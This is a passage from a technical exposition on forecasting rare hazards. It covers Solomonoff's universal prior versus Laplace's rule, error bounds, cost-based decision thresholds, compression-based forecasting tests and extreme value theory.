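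One remedy is to give θ = 0, the hypothesis that the event never happens, a weight of its own. *Resolving the induction problem* (2020) describes a prior by the statistician Harold Jeffreys that puts half the weight on "never" and spreads the rest uniformly. The probability of n quiet days is then ½ + ½ × 1/(n + 1), and after n quiet days the probability of an event the next day is 1/(n + 2)². After 1,000 quiet days, that is about 1 in a million, and the probability of "never" is 99.9%. If "never" starts with 1% instead of 50%, the forecast is 1 in 11,000 and "never" still reaches 91%. Hutter points out that once an event happens, the forecasts are the same as if the prior had been uniform from the start.

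Suppose a chemical plant has run for 1,000 days without an accident and will run for 50 years (18,250 days) in total. Laplace's rule gives a 95% chance of at least one accident before it closes, while Jeffreys's prior gives 0.09%. Both estimates use the same record, so the thousandfold difference comes entirely from the probability each assigned, before the plant opened, to an accident never happening.

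### The universal prior's forecast

The universal prior M gives positive weight both to "never" and to a first event on every possible date. Hutter proves that after n quiet days its forecast of an event is

M(1 | n quiet days) = 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor

Here K(n) is the complexity of the number n, defined using only programs that mark their own end, so that the computer can detect where the description of n stops.

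For the lower bound, any program that prints n quiet days can be turned into one that predicts the event. The new program starts with the shortest description of n and a fixed set of instructions to run the old program for n entries and then print a 1. This adds K(n) bits plus a constant to the program's length, so the new program has 2^(−K(n)) of the old one's weight, up to a constant factor.

The upper bound starts from the probability M gives to n quiet days followed by a first event. These outcomes are mutually exclusive for different n, so their probabilities sum to at most 1, and a program can approximate each one from below. Any assignment with these two properties gives n at most a constant times 2^(−K(n)). The forecast after n quiet days is this probability divided by the probability of n quiet days. The divisor is never below the weight of the program that prints zeros forever,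 so the division raises the bound by at most a constant factor.

The values 2^(−K(n)) sum to at most 1 over all n, so M's forecasts along an endless quiet record have a finite sum. The sum of Laplace's forecasts, 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, grows without limit. As the quiet record grows, the sum of M's remaining forecasts shrinks towards zero, so M, unlike Laplace's rule, gives a probability approaching zero that the event will ever happen.

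*Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that the total probability of the event ever happening falls more slowly than any computable rate as the record without it grows. Some enormous numbers, such as 10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰, have short descriptions, and no record that people could collect would be evidence against a first event after that many days. In practice, only the part of the probability that falls within the next few years or centuries matters.

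### Dates near one million

A number n with no special pattern takes about log n + 2 log log n bits to describe, with log n bits for its digits and the rest to say how many digits there are. Rathmanner and Hutter give 982,093 as an example of such a number. For this number, the formula gives 28.54 bits, which corresponds to a probability of 2^(−28.54), or about 1 in 390 million.

The number 1,048,576 has a much shorter description because it equals 2²⁰. This description needs only the exponent, which takes about 8.5 bits by the same formula, and an instruction to raise 2 to that power. If the instruction takes ten bits, the total is 18.5 bits and the forecast is about 1 in 380,000.

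| Forecast of an event on the next day | After 982,093 quiet days | After 1,048,576 quiet days |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 1 in 982,095 | 1 in 1,048,578 |
| Krichevsky–Trofimov | 1 in 1,964,188 | 1 in 2,097,154 |
| Half the weight on "never" | 1 in 960 billion | 1 in 1.1 trillion |
| 2^(−K(n)), ignoring the constant | 1 in 390 million | 1 in 380,000 |

The rules based on counting give nearly the same probability on both dates, but 2^(−K(n)) is a thousand times larger on the simpler date. These differences average out over longer periods. Another formula in Hutter's paper gives the sum of 2^(−K(n)) for all n from 2²⁰ up to 2²¹ as about 2^(−K(20)), or roughly 1 in 370. Laplace's rule gives almost even odds for the same period.

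The last row of the table is not reliable as it stands, because the size of the constant factor depends on the universal computer. If the constant adds or removes ten bits, the forecast for the ordinary date could range from 1 in 400 billion to 1 in 380,000. Hutter treats 100 as a reasonable size for a constant of this kind, and 100 bits correspond to a factor of about 10³⁰. Because K can't be computed, a date that looks ordinary may also have a short description that nobody has found, in which case the true value is higher than the table suggests.

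Hutter concedes that fear of simple dates "looks odd", but he defends it with examples. Engineers expected software failures on 1 January 2000, eclipses follow regular timetables, and the number of cells in an early embryo doubles at each division. A 20-bit counter overflows after 2²⁰ steps, and a machine that relies on it may fail then.

In most of these cases, whether a time has a simple number depends on how time is counted. The first day of 2000 is a simple date in the calendar but not in a count of days since a river gauge was installed. A forecaster who has only the count would raise the probability on the wrong days. Hutter adds that we often don't know exactly when a sequence started, and averaging over the possible starting dates smooths out the peaks. If 1,000 starting dates are equally likely, the peak at 2²⁰ contributes only a thousandth of its height, which in the example above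 only doubles the forecast for an ordinary day.

### What approximations do to the forecast

M never gives an event a probability of exactly zero, but its approximations can. Sempere's algorithm does so whenever every program left in its set predicts another day without the event. If the event then happens, the algorithm's log loss is infinite.

A limit on program length can exclude programs that predict a first event on a date with no short description, while keeping those for simpler dates. Suppose the instruction "stay quiet for n days, then print a 1" takes five bits plus the description of n. The program for a first event after 2²⁰ quiet days is then about 24 bits long, and the one for 982,093 is about 34. A search of all programs up to 30 bits finds the first but not the second. Unless some shorter program predicts an event after 982,093 quiet days, the forecast probability for that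 day is exactly zero. The approximation thus keeps the universal forecast's oddly high probabilities on simple dates but loses its small positive probabilities on all the other days.

A time limit has a different effect because it cuts off slow programs, even short ones. Suppose a machine checks a billion whole numbers a day for some property, and an accident happens when it finds the first example, on day one million. A short program can simulate the machine, but it needs at least 10¹⁵ steps to reach that day. If an approximation stops every program after 10¹² steps, it loses the simulation after day 1,000. Faster programs that state the date outright remain, so the forecast need not fall to zero. But if the simulation takes 18 bits and the date takes 28.5, the forecast for the day of the accident is about 1,500 times lower than without the limit.

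Forecasts of zero are easy to avoid by mixing the approximation with Laplace's rule and giving the rule a prior weight of, say, 1%. If the rest of the mixture assigns probability 1 to each day being quiet, the forecast probability of an event after 1,000 quiet days is about 1 in 99 million. If the event then happens, the log loss is 27 bits instead of infinite. But a forecast that low would persuade hardly anyone to prepare.

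### Is the universal forecast reasonable for a hazard?

The usual test case is the *sunrise problem* of how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given that it has always risen so far. Laplace took recorded history to cover 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and offered odds of 1,826,214 to 1 on another sunrise. He immediately added that the odds would be incomparably greater for someone who understood what regulates the days and seasons. Rathmanner and Hutter report that many critics ignored this remark. One objected that, by the same rule, a ten-year-old child would have an 11/12 probability of surviving another year and an 80-year-old man would have an 81/82 probability.

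Laplace's rule also implies that the sun has almost an even chance of failing to rise at least once in the next 5,000 years. We are confident that it won't fail because of astronomy, which a count of sunrises leaves out. Hutter considers it more than questionable to model sunrises as independent trials. He proposes that a forecaster put all relevant scientific knowledge before the record and let M predict what comes next. With so much data, predictions based on different reasonable universal computers should differ less. For a hazard at a plant, this knowledge would include how the plant works and what has happened at similar plants, and it may be far more useful than the number of days without an accident.

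Hutter counts the confirmation of universal laws among M's main advantages. People have observed only a tiny fraction of all ravens, yet they strongly believe that all ravens are black. After 1,000 ravens from a population of a million have been observed, all of them black, Laplace's rule gives this law a probability of only 0.1%. Under M, the law's probability approaches 1 as observations accumulate, and this does not require the observed ravens to be a random sample.

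This is attractive for laws of nature but less so for hazards. "This dam never fails" is as short a hypothesis as a law of physics, although engineers may know that the dam can fail. Suppose an accident has an independent chance of 1 in 10,000 each day. There is a 90% chance that the first 1,000 days are quiet, so we learn little from such a record. After those days, Laplace's rule gives a forecast of about 1 in 1,000, which is ten times too high. The universal formula for ordinary dates gives about 1 in 100,000, which is ten times too low even before including the unknown constant. If the true chance were 1 in a million, Laplace's rule would be a thousand times too high and the universal formula ten times too high. A rule that uses only the record of quiet days gives the same forecast in both cases, so it cannot be right in both.

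Evidence never changes the relative probabilities of two hypotheses that both imply it, which Karl Popper found "shattering". Martin and colleagues adapt one of his examples. One hypothesis is that all swans are white, and the other is that all swans are black except in Raleigh, where they are white. Observing swans only in Raleigh can never change the odds between the two. Similarly, a thousand successful tests in calm weather cannot distinguish "the machine is safe" from "the machine is safe in calm weather".

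Advocates of M would answer that the exception takes extra bits to describe and so starts with less weight. But the choice of universal computer can reverse that order. Neth connects this point with the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue", which applies to things that are green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. In the case of a machine, the exception for bad weather may well be the more plausible hypothesis, however many bits it takes to describe.

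### When good news lowers belief in safety

So far each quiet day has counted in favour of "never", but it does not always do so when the record contains more than two kinds of entry. Under *Nicod's criterion*, observing a black raven should raise our belief that all ravens are black. Leike and Hutter prove that M violates this criterion.

Leike and Hutter's example has the same structure as this one. Each day a machine is off, runs safely, or runs and fails. The law is that it never fails. Half of the prior weight goes to "always off", a quarter to "runs safely every day", and a quarter to "runs safely once, then fails every day". The first two hypotheses agree with the law, so it starts with a probability of 75%. A safe run on the first day rules out "always off" and leaves the other two equally likely, so the probability of the law falls to 50%. They mix a small share of M into such a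 prior, and the result is itself the universal prior of some universal computer.

The effect does not depend on a contrived computer. Without rescaling, M includes programs that print part of the record and then calculate forever. Such a program never prints a counterexample, so it counts in favour of the law until the next entry arrives and eliminates it. Leike and Hutter show that on any computable record without counterexamples, belief in the law falls on infinitely many days. Rescaling the forecasts so that they add up to one reduces this to finitely many days. If the record has only two kinds of entry, quiet and event, a quiet day never lowers a rescaled forecaster's belief in "never", since "never" predicted that day with certainty. When the observations are partly random, their proof does not establish whether belief rises or falls, and the direction can depend on the universal computer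 or on chance.

Leike and Hutter blame the criterion rather than M, and an example from the statistician I. J. Good supports them. One world contains 100 black ravens and a million other birds. Another contains 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. If both worlds are equally likely and a bird drawn at random is a black raven, the probability that we live in the first world falls from 50% to 9%, because black ravens are about ten times as common in the second. A safety record can likewise make an accident seem more likely. If residents of a town had assumed that no trains carrying explosives used their line, a report that one had passed through safely would give them more reason to expect an explosion.

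## Why small total error does not mean good forecasts of rare events

The convergence theorem limits the total error of M's forecasts over an endless record. When events are rare, a forecaster who never expects one is right on most days. A forecaster can therefore have a small total error and still miss every event for a very long time.

### The bound on total squared error

Let μ be the computable source of the data. A day's *squared error* is the square of the difference between the forecast probability of an event and the probability μ gives. Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, restates a result that Solomonoff published in 1978:

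expected total squared error ≤ K(μ) · ln 2 / 2

Here K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, and the bound applies to M's rescaled forecasts. (A more careful statement adds a constant that depends on the universal computer.)

The proof uses log loss to bound squared error. By the regret bound, M's total expected log loss exceeds μ's by at most K(μ) bits, or K(μ) ln 2 in natural logarithms. On each day, the squared error is at most half of the expected extra log loss in natural logarithms. For example, if the true chance is 50% and the forecast is 10%, the squared error is 0.16 and half of the extra loss is 0.26. Adding up all the days gives the bound.

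For a source of 100 bits, the bound on M's total squared error is about 35. Suppose such a source produces events on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, which gives twenty events in the first million days, or about 2,700 years. A forecast of 0% on the day of an event is a complete miss and has a squared error of 1, so a forecaster who ignores the record and says 0% every day has a total error of 20 over that period. Because 20 is below the bound, the theorem doesn't show that M does any better than this forecaster in those years. It doesn't rule out a complete miss on every event until the 35th, which falls on day 17,179,869,184, about 47 million years after the start.

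A description length of 100 bits is a high estimate for such a simple rule. With 30 bits the bound is 10.4, which still allows a complete miss on each of the first ten events.

Log loss gives a stronger guarantee. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007) note in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* that for a source without randomness, M's total log loss is at most K(μ) bits, or K(μ) ln 2 in natural logarithms. If this limit is 100 bits, M could give each of twenty events that occur a probability of 1 in 32, or about 3%. It could not give all twenty a probability of 1 in 1,000, because the loss would total 199 bits. But it could do so for ten of them if its other forecasts were almost perfect.

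Squared error is an even weaker test when the events are random, because it hardly distinguishes one small probability from another. Suppose the true chance is 1 in 1,000 every day and a forecaster always says 1 in 10,000. The squared error is less than one millionth a day, so it would take 43 million days to reach a total of 35. The expected extra log loss is 0.002 bits a day, which reaches 100 bits after about 49,000 days, or 135 years, when about 49 events have happened.

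Both bounds apply to total error and do not show when the errors occur. Hutter acknowledges that they give no guarantee about the next observation after a fixed number of observations. He also gives a bound on future errors, which depends on how many bits it takes to describe μ given the record so far. In his example, a sequence repeats one image that takes a million bits to describe. The bound on the total allows about a million errors, but once the image has appeared, the bound on M's future errors is a small constant.

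A record without events brings no such improvement. A thousand days without an event give almost no information about the dates of later events, so a source that took 100 bits to describe at the start still takes about 100. The bound falls only when the record contains information about the schedule, and most of that information comes from events.

### How quickly events correct the forecast

These bounds describe the worst case. A mixture predictor can learn quickly from a few rare events, because each one is strong evidence against any hypothesis that gave it a low probability.

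Suppose one hypothesis, the *rule*, predicts the exact date of every event. A second treats events as random, with a chance of 1 in 1,000 each day. When an event happens on a predicted date, the rule gave it probability 1 and the second hypothesis gave it 1/1,000, which favours the rule by log₂ 1,000 = 9.97 bits. On each quiet day, the second hypothesis gave the outcome a probability of 0.999, which favours the rule by 0.0014 bits. If 999 quiet days precede each event, they add 1.44 bits, for a total of about 11.4 bits per event.

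Suppose the rule takes 50 bits more to describe than the rival, so its prior weight is 2⁵⁰ times smaller. The evidence for the rule totals 45.6 bits after four events and 57 bits after five, so its weight first exceeds the rival's at the fifth event. The table shows a mixture of the rule and the rival.

| Event | Evidence for the rule before that day | Rule's weight | Forecast for that day |
|---|---|---|---|
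| 1st | 1.4 bits | below 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 2nd | 12.8 bits | below 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 3rd | 24.3 bits | below 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 4th | 35.7 bits | below 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 5th | 47.1 bits | 12% | 12% |
| 6th | 58.5 bits | 99.7% | 99.7% |

Five events are few for learning a rule that started with less than a trillionth of the rival's weight. Rarer events each provide more evidence but are further apart. If the rival's chance is 1 in 10,000 and events are about 10,000 days apart, each event favours the rule by 14.7 bits. The rule overtakes the rival at the fourth event, after 110 years instead of 14.

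The calculation doesn't help if the rule is outside the hypothesis class, because no number of events can raise a weight of zero. This is why the mixture with a ten-day window never learned the powers of two.

It also doesn't help if the first event is the one that matters. The 999 quiet days before it favour the rule by only 1.4 bits, so the forecast for the first event depends almost entirely on the prior weights. The mixture would give that event a probability of at least one half only if the rule were at most about 1.4 bits longer than the rival. If the first event destroys the plant the forecaster is monitoring, the events in the later rows of the table never occur.

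An approximate predictor may not learn at this speed even if its designer meant to include the rule. For a source with a prior weight of 2⁻⁵⁰, Li and Teng's bound allows an extra squared error on the order of a million, even if the average log loss is only one billionth of a bit too high. They compare this with experiments on *distillation*, in which developers train a small model to copy a larger one. The small model can become more accurate on average but less accurate on rare classes of data.

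### Warning signs in a noisy record

A forecaster seldom needs to predict everything in a record. Suppose an instrument gives a reading of 0 or 1 each evening, and the next entry is 1 if the river floods overnight and 0 if it doesn't. The readings depend on the weather and may follow no rule that a program could express. But if a flood follows every reading of 1 and never follows a 0, the forecaster only needs to notice that each flood entry matches the reading before it.

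Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, study whether M can find such a regularity. Their main example is a sequence in which every second entry repeats the one before it and the remaining entries are arbitrary. One practical use they have in mind is learning to recognise written characters, where a simple rule may determine each image's label even if no computable process generates the images.

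M's usual guarantees don't show that it forecasts floods well. The convergence theorem applies only if the whole record, including the noise, comes from a computable source. The regret bound applies to any record, but it limits only the total loss over all entries. M might save many bits by using partial patterns in the readings and lose as many on the flood entries without exceeding the bound.

The main theorem concerns a program f that, after any record, either names the next entry or abstains. If f is never wrong on the actual record and makes infinitely many predictions, then the normalised (rescaled) form of M assigns probabilities approaching 1 to the entries that f names. This holds however the other entries arise.

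The proof concerns programs that print the record so far and then an entry that contradicts f. A computer can tell where such an output ends, because it ends at the first entry that contradicts f. Up to a constant factor, these programs therefore have no more weight than the programs that print exactly that string and mark their own end. For a string x, the combined weight of such self-ending programs is about 2^(−K(x)). Along every endless sequence, this becomes negligible compared with M(x), which also includes the programs that keep printing. The wrong entry's share of the weight therefore tends to zero.

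Without rescaling, M can fail even on the copying pattern, because some programs stop printing partway through a record. Lattimore and colleagues construct a sequence in which such programs repeatedly hold almost all the weight, and then double it by writing every entry twice. On the doubled sequence, M's probability for the second copy does not converge to 1. It stays above some positive constant while the probability of the wrong entry tends to zero, so M eventually gives the right entry the higher probability. But someone who takes the unrescaled probability as the chance of a flood may keep underestimating that chance after a warning that has never been wrong.

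The theorem shows that normalised M eventually learns to use a perfect warning sign, even if the rest of the record is noisy. However, the warning must recur infinitely often, and the theorem gives no limit on how many floods M may miss first. Lattimore and colleagues leave a rate of convergence as an open problem. They suggest that the total error on the predicted entries might be bounded in terms of the complexity of f, but they have not proved it. The theorem also does not carry over to a computable approximation, which may lack the hypothesis that expresses the warning.

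Real warnings also give false alarms. Lattimore and colleagues leave open whether their result extends to patterns that are partly random, but we can still calculate how fast a mixture learns such a pattern if the right hypothesis is on its list. Suppose that 30% of alarms precede a flood, every flood follows an alarm, and floods happen once in 1,000 days on average. Compare a correct rule about alarms with a rival that ignores them and always assigns floods a probability of 1 in 1,000. For each flood, the correct rule gains 8.2 bits on the flood itself and 1.4 bits on the days without alarms, and loses 1.2 bits on about 2.3 false alarms. The net gain is 8.5 bits per flood, so a rule 50 bits longer than the rival overtakes it at about the sixth flood, instead of the fifth if there were no false alarms.

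### The universal computer matters most when events are few

The rival's initial 50-bit advantage depends on the choice of universal computer. If translating between two computers takes c bits, switching can lengthen one hypothesis by up to c bits and shorten the other by as much, so the difference in their lengths can change by up to 2c bits.

| Extra length of the rule | Event at which it takes the lead | Time until then |
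|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1st | 3 years |
| 50 bits | 5th | 14 years |
| 150 bits | 14th | 38 years |

These differences in length hardly matter for frequent events. If the rival gives each day's entry a probability of 50% and the rule predicts it with certainty, the rule gains one bit a day, so an extra 100 bits of length delays the rule by 100 days. When events are 1,000 days apart, the same 100 bits delay it by about nine events, or 24 years.

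The theorem on total squared error holds for all of these computers because its bound depends on K(μ), which changes with the computer. If μ has a longer description on one computer, the bound is larger and permits more misses. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* notes that a sufficiently poor choice of computer can make the error bounds arbitrarily large.

For rare events, the length of the record in days is therefore a poor guide to whether the choice still matters. A record of 10,000 days may contain plenty of data for forecasting rain, but if it contains no floods, it provides only about 14 bits of evidence for "a flood is impossible" over "a flood has a 1 in 1,000 chance each day", and no information about the date on which a first flood would occur.

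Hutter recommends placing background knowledge before the record, which can remove the delay. If that knowledge includes the mechanism behind the dates, the rule takes few additional bits to specify and may have the most weight from the start.

### Scores and stakes

A forecaster can have a good score and still be a poor guide to action, because log loss depends only on the probabilities and the outcomes, not on how much harm the outcomes cause. A flood that ruins a town adds the same number of bits to the loss as one that only wets a car park, if the forecaster gave both the same low probability.

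To decide whether to act, one needs the costs as well. Hutter's general formula says to take a precaution when the probability of the event exceeds

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + saving from a justified alarm)

Suppose a town can close a flood barrier for $10,000 a day. A flood does $10 million of damage if the barrier is open and none if it is closed. A false alarm costs $10,000 and a justified one saves a net $9.99 million, so the town should close the barrier whenever the chance of a flood is above 1 in 1,000.

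Near this threshold, tiny differences between forecasts can lead to opposite decisions. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) points out this problem for agents that plan with approximate predictors. A forecast of 1 in 900 closes the barrier, and one of 1 in 1,100 leaves it open. The log losses of these two forecasts differ by 0.0003 bits on a quiet day and by 0.3 bits on the day of a flood, when the costs of the two decisions differ by $9.99 million. If the true chance is about 1 in 1,000, both decisions have about the same expected cost. But if it is 1 in 50, leaving the barrier open has an expected cost of $200,000 a day.

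Two forecasters can also reach nearly the same score in very different ways. Suppose they work for the town for 1,000 days, during which there is one flood. Forecaster A gives a 1 in 2,000 chance of a flood every day. Forecaster B usually gives the same chance but raises it to 1 in 500 on 50 days when the ground is saturated, and the flood happens on one of those days. B also misreads an instrument once and forecasts a 75% chance of a flood on a day when none happens.

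| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss on the day of the flood | 10.97 bits | 8.97 bits |
| Log loss on the day of the 75% forecast | 0.00 bits | 2.00 bits |
| Log loss on all other days | 0.72 bits | 0.83 bits |
| Total log loss | 11.69 bits | 11.79 bits |
| Days with the barrier closed | 0 | 51 |
| Total cost to the town | $10 million | $510,000 |

A has the slightly better score, but following A's forecasts costs the town almost twenty times as much. B gained two bits on the day of the flood and lost them on the false alarm, but the false alarm cost $10,000 while the correct warning saved nearly $10 million. A's lead is clearer in squared error against the actual outcomes, 1.00 to 1.56. B's false alarm adds 0.56 to its error, and raising the forecast from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 500 on the day of the flood reduces it by almost nothing.

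Counting wrong guesses would be no better. If floods have an independent chance of 1 in 1,000 each day, even someone who knows this makes the fewest errors by guessing "no flood" every day, and misses every flood. Hutter proves that guesses based on M make nearly as few errors as those of any other predictor, but in this example making the fewest errors means never predicting a flood.

A forecaster that gave the correct probabilities would avoid the conflict, because they minimise both the expected log loss and, with the right threshold, the expected cost. Since M's forecasts approach the correct probabilities, decisions based on them eventually become nearly as good as those of someone who knows the source. Hutter bounds the expected loss from these decisions, with losses scaled so that the largest possible loss in a day is 1. If someone who knows a 100-bit source could avoid all loss, the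 total expected loss of decisions based on M is at most 139. If the largest daily loss is a $10 million flood, that bound is $1.39 billion.

The town could instead score its forecasters by what their advice costs. B would then score much better than A, but only for users whose costs are similar to the town's. Suppose a factory on the same river can avoid $10 million of flood damage by shutting down for a day, which costs $1 million. Its threshold is 10%, so it would ignore B's forecast of 1 in 500 on the day of the flood and shut down only for the false alarm. Following B would cost the factory $11 million, compared with $10 million for following A. Scoring only the days with floods would not help either, because a forecaster who said 100% every day would get a perfect score.

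## Forecasting hazards from past data with compression and tail models

Researchers have tested two restricted classes of hypotheses on real data. File compressors detect many kinds of repetition, and any of them can be used to make forecasts. Extreme value theory leaves out most patterns and models only a distribution's *tail*, the probabilities of its largest values.

### Turning a file compressor into a forecaster

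A compressor shortens a record by exploiting regularities in it, so a continuation that fits those regularities adds fewer bits than one that breaks them. To make a forecast, we append each possible continuation to the record, compress the resulting files and compare their sizes. If the compressed version of a record X has |φ(X)| bits, its probability is

P(X) = 2^(−|φ(X)|) / (the sum of 2^(−|φ(Y)|) over all records Y of the same length)

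A continuation that takes one bit less to encode is therefore twice as probable. The formula resembles the universal prior, with the compressed file in place of the program.

In *Application of data compression techniques to time series forecasting*, Chirikhin and Ryabko (2019) give the example record 00011100011100011, whose pattern continues with 10. They try all four two-digit continuations with two common compressors, zlib and ppmd. Zlib looks for repeated passages, while ppmd predicts each symbol from the ones just before it, much as context tree weighting does.

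| Next two entries | Size with zlib | Size with ppmd | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 144 bits | 120 bits | 0.4% |
| 01 | 144 bits | 120 bits | 0.4% |
| 10 | 128 bits | 112 bits | 98.8% |
| 11 | 136 bits | 120 bits | 0.4% |

The probabilities come from a mixture that gives each compressor a weight of one half. The ppmd files are shorter, so they determine almost the whole result. Adding the last two rows gives a 99.2% chance that the next entry is 1.

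All the sizes are multiples of eight bits because files consist of whole bytes, so small probabilities are very coarse. If a compressor forecasts one day ahead and an event adds zero, one or two bytes more than a quiet day, the event's probability is 1/2, 1/257 or 1/65,537. No value in between is possible, so a single compressor of this kind cannot distinguish a chance of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 10,000.

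For measurements such as river levels, Chirikhin and Ryabko divide the range of values into equal intervals and replace each measurement with the number of its interval. Wide intervals lose detail and narrow ones keep noise that the compressor cannot shorten, so the method mixes forecasts based on different numbers of intervals. The range has to include every past value, and the forecaster must decide how far to extend it above the highest one, because a range that ends at that value gives a record flood a probability of zero.

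### Tests on solar and magnetic activity

Chirikhin and Ryabko compared forecasts made with compressors to official forecasts of two series. The first is the monthly T-index, which indicates the highest radio frequencies that the ionosphere, a layer of the upper atmosphere, can bend back to Earth. They used T-index data starting in 1938 and forecast up to 18 months ahead from each month between January 2011 and July 2017. The second is the Kp-index, which grades magnetic disturbances from 0 to 9 every three hours. They forecast it up to three days ahead on each of 53 days in early 2018. The table gives the mean absolute error, the average distance between the forecast and the actual value.

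| Series and lead time | Official forecast | zlib | ppmd |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-index, 1 month | 12.2 | 11.3 | 11.2 |
| T-index, 18 months | 24.1 | 38.1 | 28.3 |
| T-index, average over 1–18 months | 19.5 | 20.8 | 22.8 |
| Kp-index, 3 hours | 1.11 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Kp-index, 3 days | 1.21 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| Kp-index, average over 3 days | 1.13 | 1.19 | 1.14 |

The compressors did better than the official forecasters at the shortest lead times and worse at the longest. This is a respectable result for software that wasn't designed to predict space weather. But the comparison lacks a naive baseline, such as repeating the latest value, so it is unclear how much of the short-range advantage comes from compression.

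A mixture of three compressors had an average error of 23.1 on the T-index, worse than zlib alone. Its errors nearly matched those of ppmd, presumably because ppmd again produced the shortest files. The regret bound guarantees that a mixture needs only a few more bits than the member that compresses best, but that member doesn't necessarily have the smallest forecast errors.

There are 10²⁴ possible continuations for 24 readings of the Kp-index, far too many to compress. Chirikhin and Ryabko therefore split the series into eight, each containing every eighth reading, and forecast three values in each. Since there are eight readings a day, each series covers a single time of day. The forecast for the next three hours then ignores the previous 21 hours, so it cannot respond to a storm that began during that time.

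The test has no separate score for severe storms. Forecasting a 2 when the reading is 8 adds only 0.014 to the average error over the 424 readings from the 53 days. Chirikhin and Ryabko also suggest using the mean of the forecast distribution as the forecast. A 5% chance of an 8 and a 95% chance of a 2 would then give a forecast of 2.3, which does not show that a storm is possible. *Compression-based methods for nonparametric density estimation, on-line prediction, regression and classification* reports an earlier test on the exchange rate between the euro and the dollar, in which a separate predictor, R, did better than the file compressor WinRAR.

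### Forecasting from simplicity alone

Dingle, Kamal and Hamzi (2022), in *A Note on A Priori Forecasting and Simplicity Bias in Time Series*, investigated what a forecaster can predict without past data. They start from Levin's result that a universal computer fed with random bits prints x with probability close to 2^(−K(x)). For simpler processes they use a weaker relation, that P(x) is at most about 2^(−K̃(x)), where K̃(x) is an estimate of the complexity of x from a compression algorithm.

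Dingle and colleagues took about 36,000 World Bank series on subjects such as health, energy and employment, and used 15 consecutive years of each. In the *high/low* method, a year counts as 1 if its value is above the series' average and 0 otherwise. In the *up/down* method, a year counts as 1 if the value then rises. A third method removes the long-term trend before recording rises and falls. The upper limit on how often a pattern occurred fell roughly as predicted as the pattern's complexity increased, although they had not fitted the relation to the frequencies.

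In a second test, they repeatedly picked two series at random and guessed that the simpler pattern was the more common one. Blind guesses would be right half the time.

| Method | All series | Health series only |
|---|---|---|
| High/low | 81% | 75% |
| Up/down | 84% | 88% |
| Up/down after removing the trend | 59% | 55% |

Removing the trend eliminates most of the success, perhaps because a steady rise or fall accounts for many of the simple patterns. Dingle and colleagues also simulated random walks with independent steps and found no relation between simplicity and frequency under the up/down method.

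The method predicts the shape of a series but not its values. The high/low version needs the average over all 15 years, which a forecaster would have to know or estimate in advance, and it puts a year slightly above average in the same category as a catastrophe. Neither these tests nor the compression tests scored rare extremes separately from ordinary values, so they provide almost no evidence about how well either approach forecasts disasters.

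### Simple patterns that rarely occur

The relation between simplicity and probability is weakest for the patterns that matter in hazard forecasting. *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (Alaskandarani and Dingle, 2022) compares two high/low patterns from the World Bank data: a run of low years followed by a run of high years, and a run of high years with a single low year in the middle. Both have the same estimated complexity, but the first is about a thousand times more common, because any gradual rise produces it, while the second requires one extreme value in an otherwise steady series. An isolated disaster has the second shape, so a forecaster who relies on simplicity would greatly overestimate its probability.

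A universal computer would not behave this way, because Levin's result implies that it produces every simple string with fairly high probability. But a natural process may have no short way of producing a particular simple pattern. *Time Series Correlations and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) also notes that natural settings lack both universal computers and purely random programs. In such processes, a simple pattern can have a high probability but does not have to.

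Most observed patterns still have probabilities close to the upper limit. Alaskandarani and Dingle cite a theorem that outcomes at least Δ bits below the limit have a combined probability of at most 2^(1−Δ), up to a constant factor. For outcomes a thousand times less likely than the limit suggests, Δ is about 10 and the combined probability is at most about 1 in 500. A method that treats the limit as the probability can therefore be accurate for almost everything that happens, yet overestimate the probability of particular rare events by a factor of a thousand.

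Alaskandarani and Dingle also tested a simple computing machine far less powerful than a universal computer. When they drew outputs in proportion to how often the machine produced them, complexity correctly predicted which of two outputs was more probable 79% of the time. The rate fell to 63% when they drew all possible outputs equally often, so that rare ones counted as much as common ones. Among World Bank patterns of equal complexity, those that switched more often between high and low tended to be less common. They suggest that such biases may also weaken forecasts based on compression.

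*Retrodicting Chaotic Systems* (2025) proposes filling gaps in a record with the values that give the whole record its shortest description. Forecasting is the special case where only the last value is missing. This could be dangerous for hazards, because if a river gauge breaks during a flood, the method would usually fill the gap with more quiet days and hide the flood.

### Extreme value theory

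*Extreme value theory* takes the opposite approach and models the extremes directly. A typical application records the highest river level of each year and fits a distribution to these annual maxima. The *generalised extreme value distribution* gives the probability that a year's maximum does not exceed z as

G(z) = exp(−[1 + c(z − m)/s]^(−1/c))

The *location* m is roughly where the maxima are centred, and the *scale* s measures how much they vary. The *shape* c determines how quickly the probability of higher levels falls. For c = 0 the formula becomes the *Gumbel distribution*, G(z) = exp(−e^(−(z − m)/s)). If c is negative, there is a highest possible level. If c is positive, the tail approximately follows a *power law*, so the probability of exceeding a high level is roughly proportional to a fixed negative power of that level. With c = 0.2, doubling an already very high level makes the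 probability of exceeding it about 32 times smaller.

The restriction to these three types comes from the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem. It states that if the maximum of more and more independent values from the same distribution, suitably shifted and rescaled, has a distribution that settles to a definite shape, that shape must belong to one of the three types. This is because the highest flood in a century is also the highest of 100 annual maxima. Once annual maxima have reached their final shape, the century's maximum must therefore have the same shape with a different location or scale, and very few formulas have this property.

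The *N-year level* is the level that a year's maximum exceeds with probability 1/N. Solving G(z) = 1 − 1/N for z gives

z = m + (s/c)(L^(−c) − 1), where L = −ln(1 − 1/N)

For c = 0 this becomes z = m − s ln L. If N is 10,000, then −ln L is 9.21, so the 10,000-year level is about 9.2 scale units above the location. With c = 0.2, the same level is (e^(0.2 × 9.21) − 1)/0.2, or about 26.5, scale units above the location.

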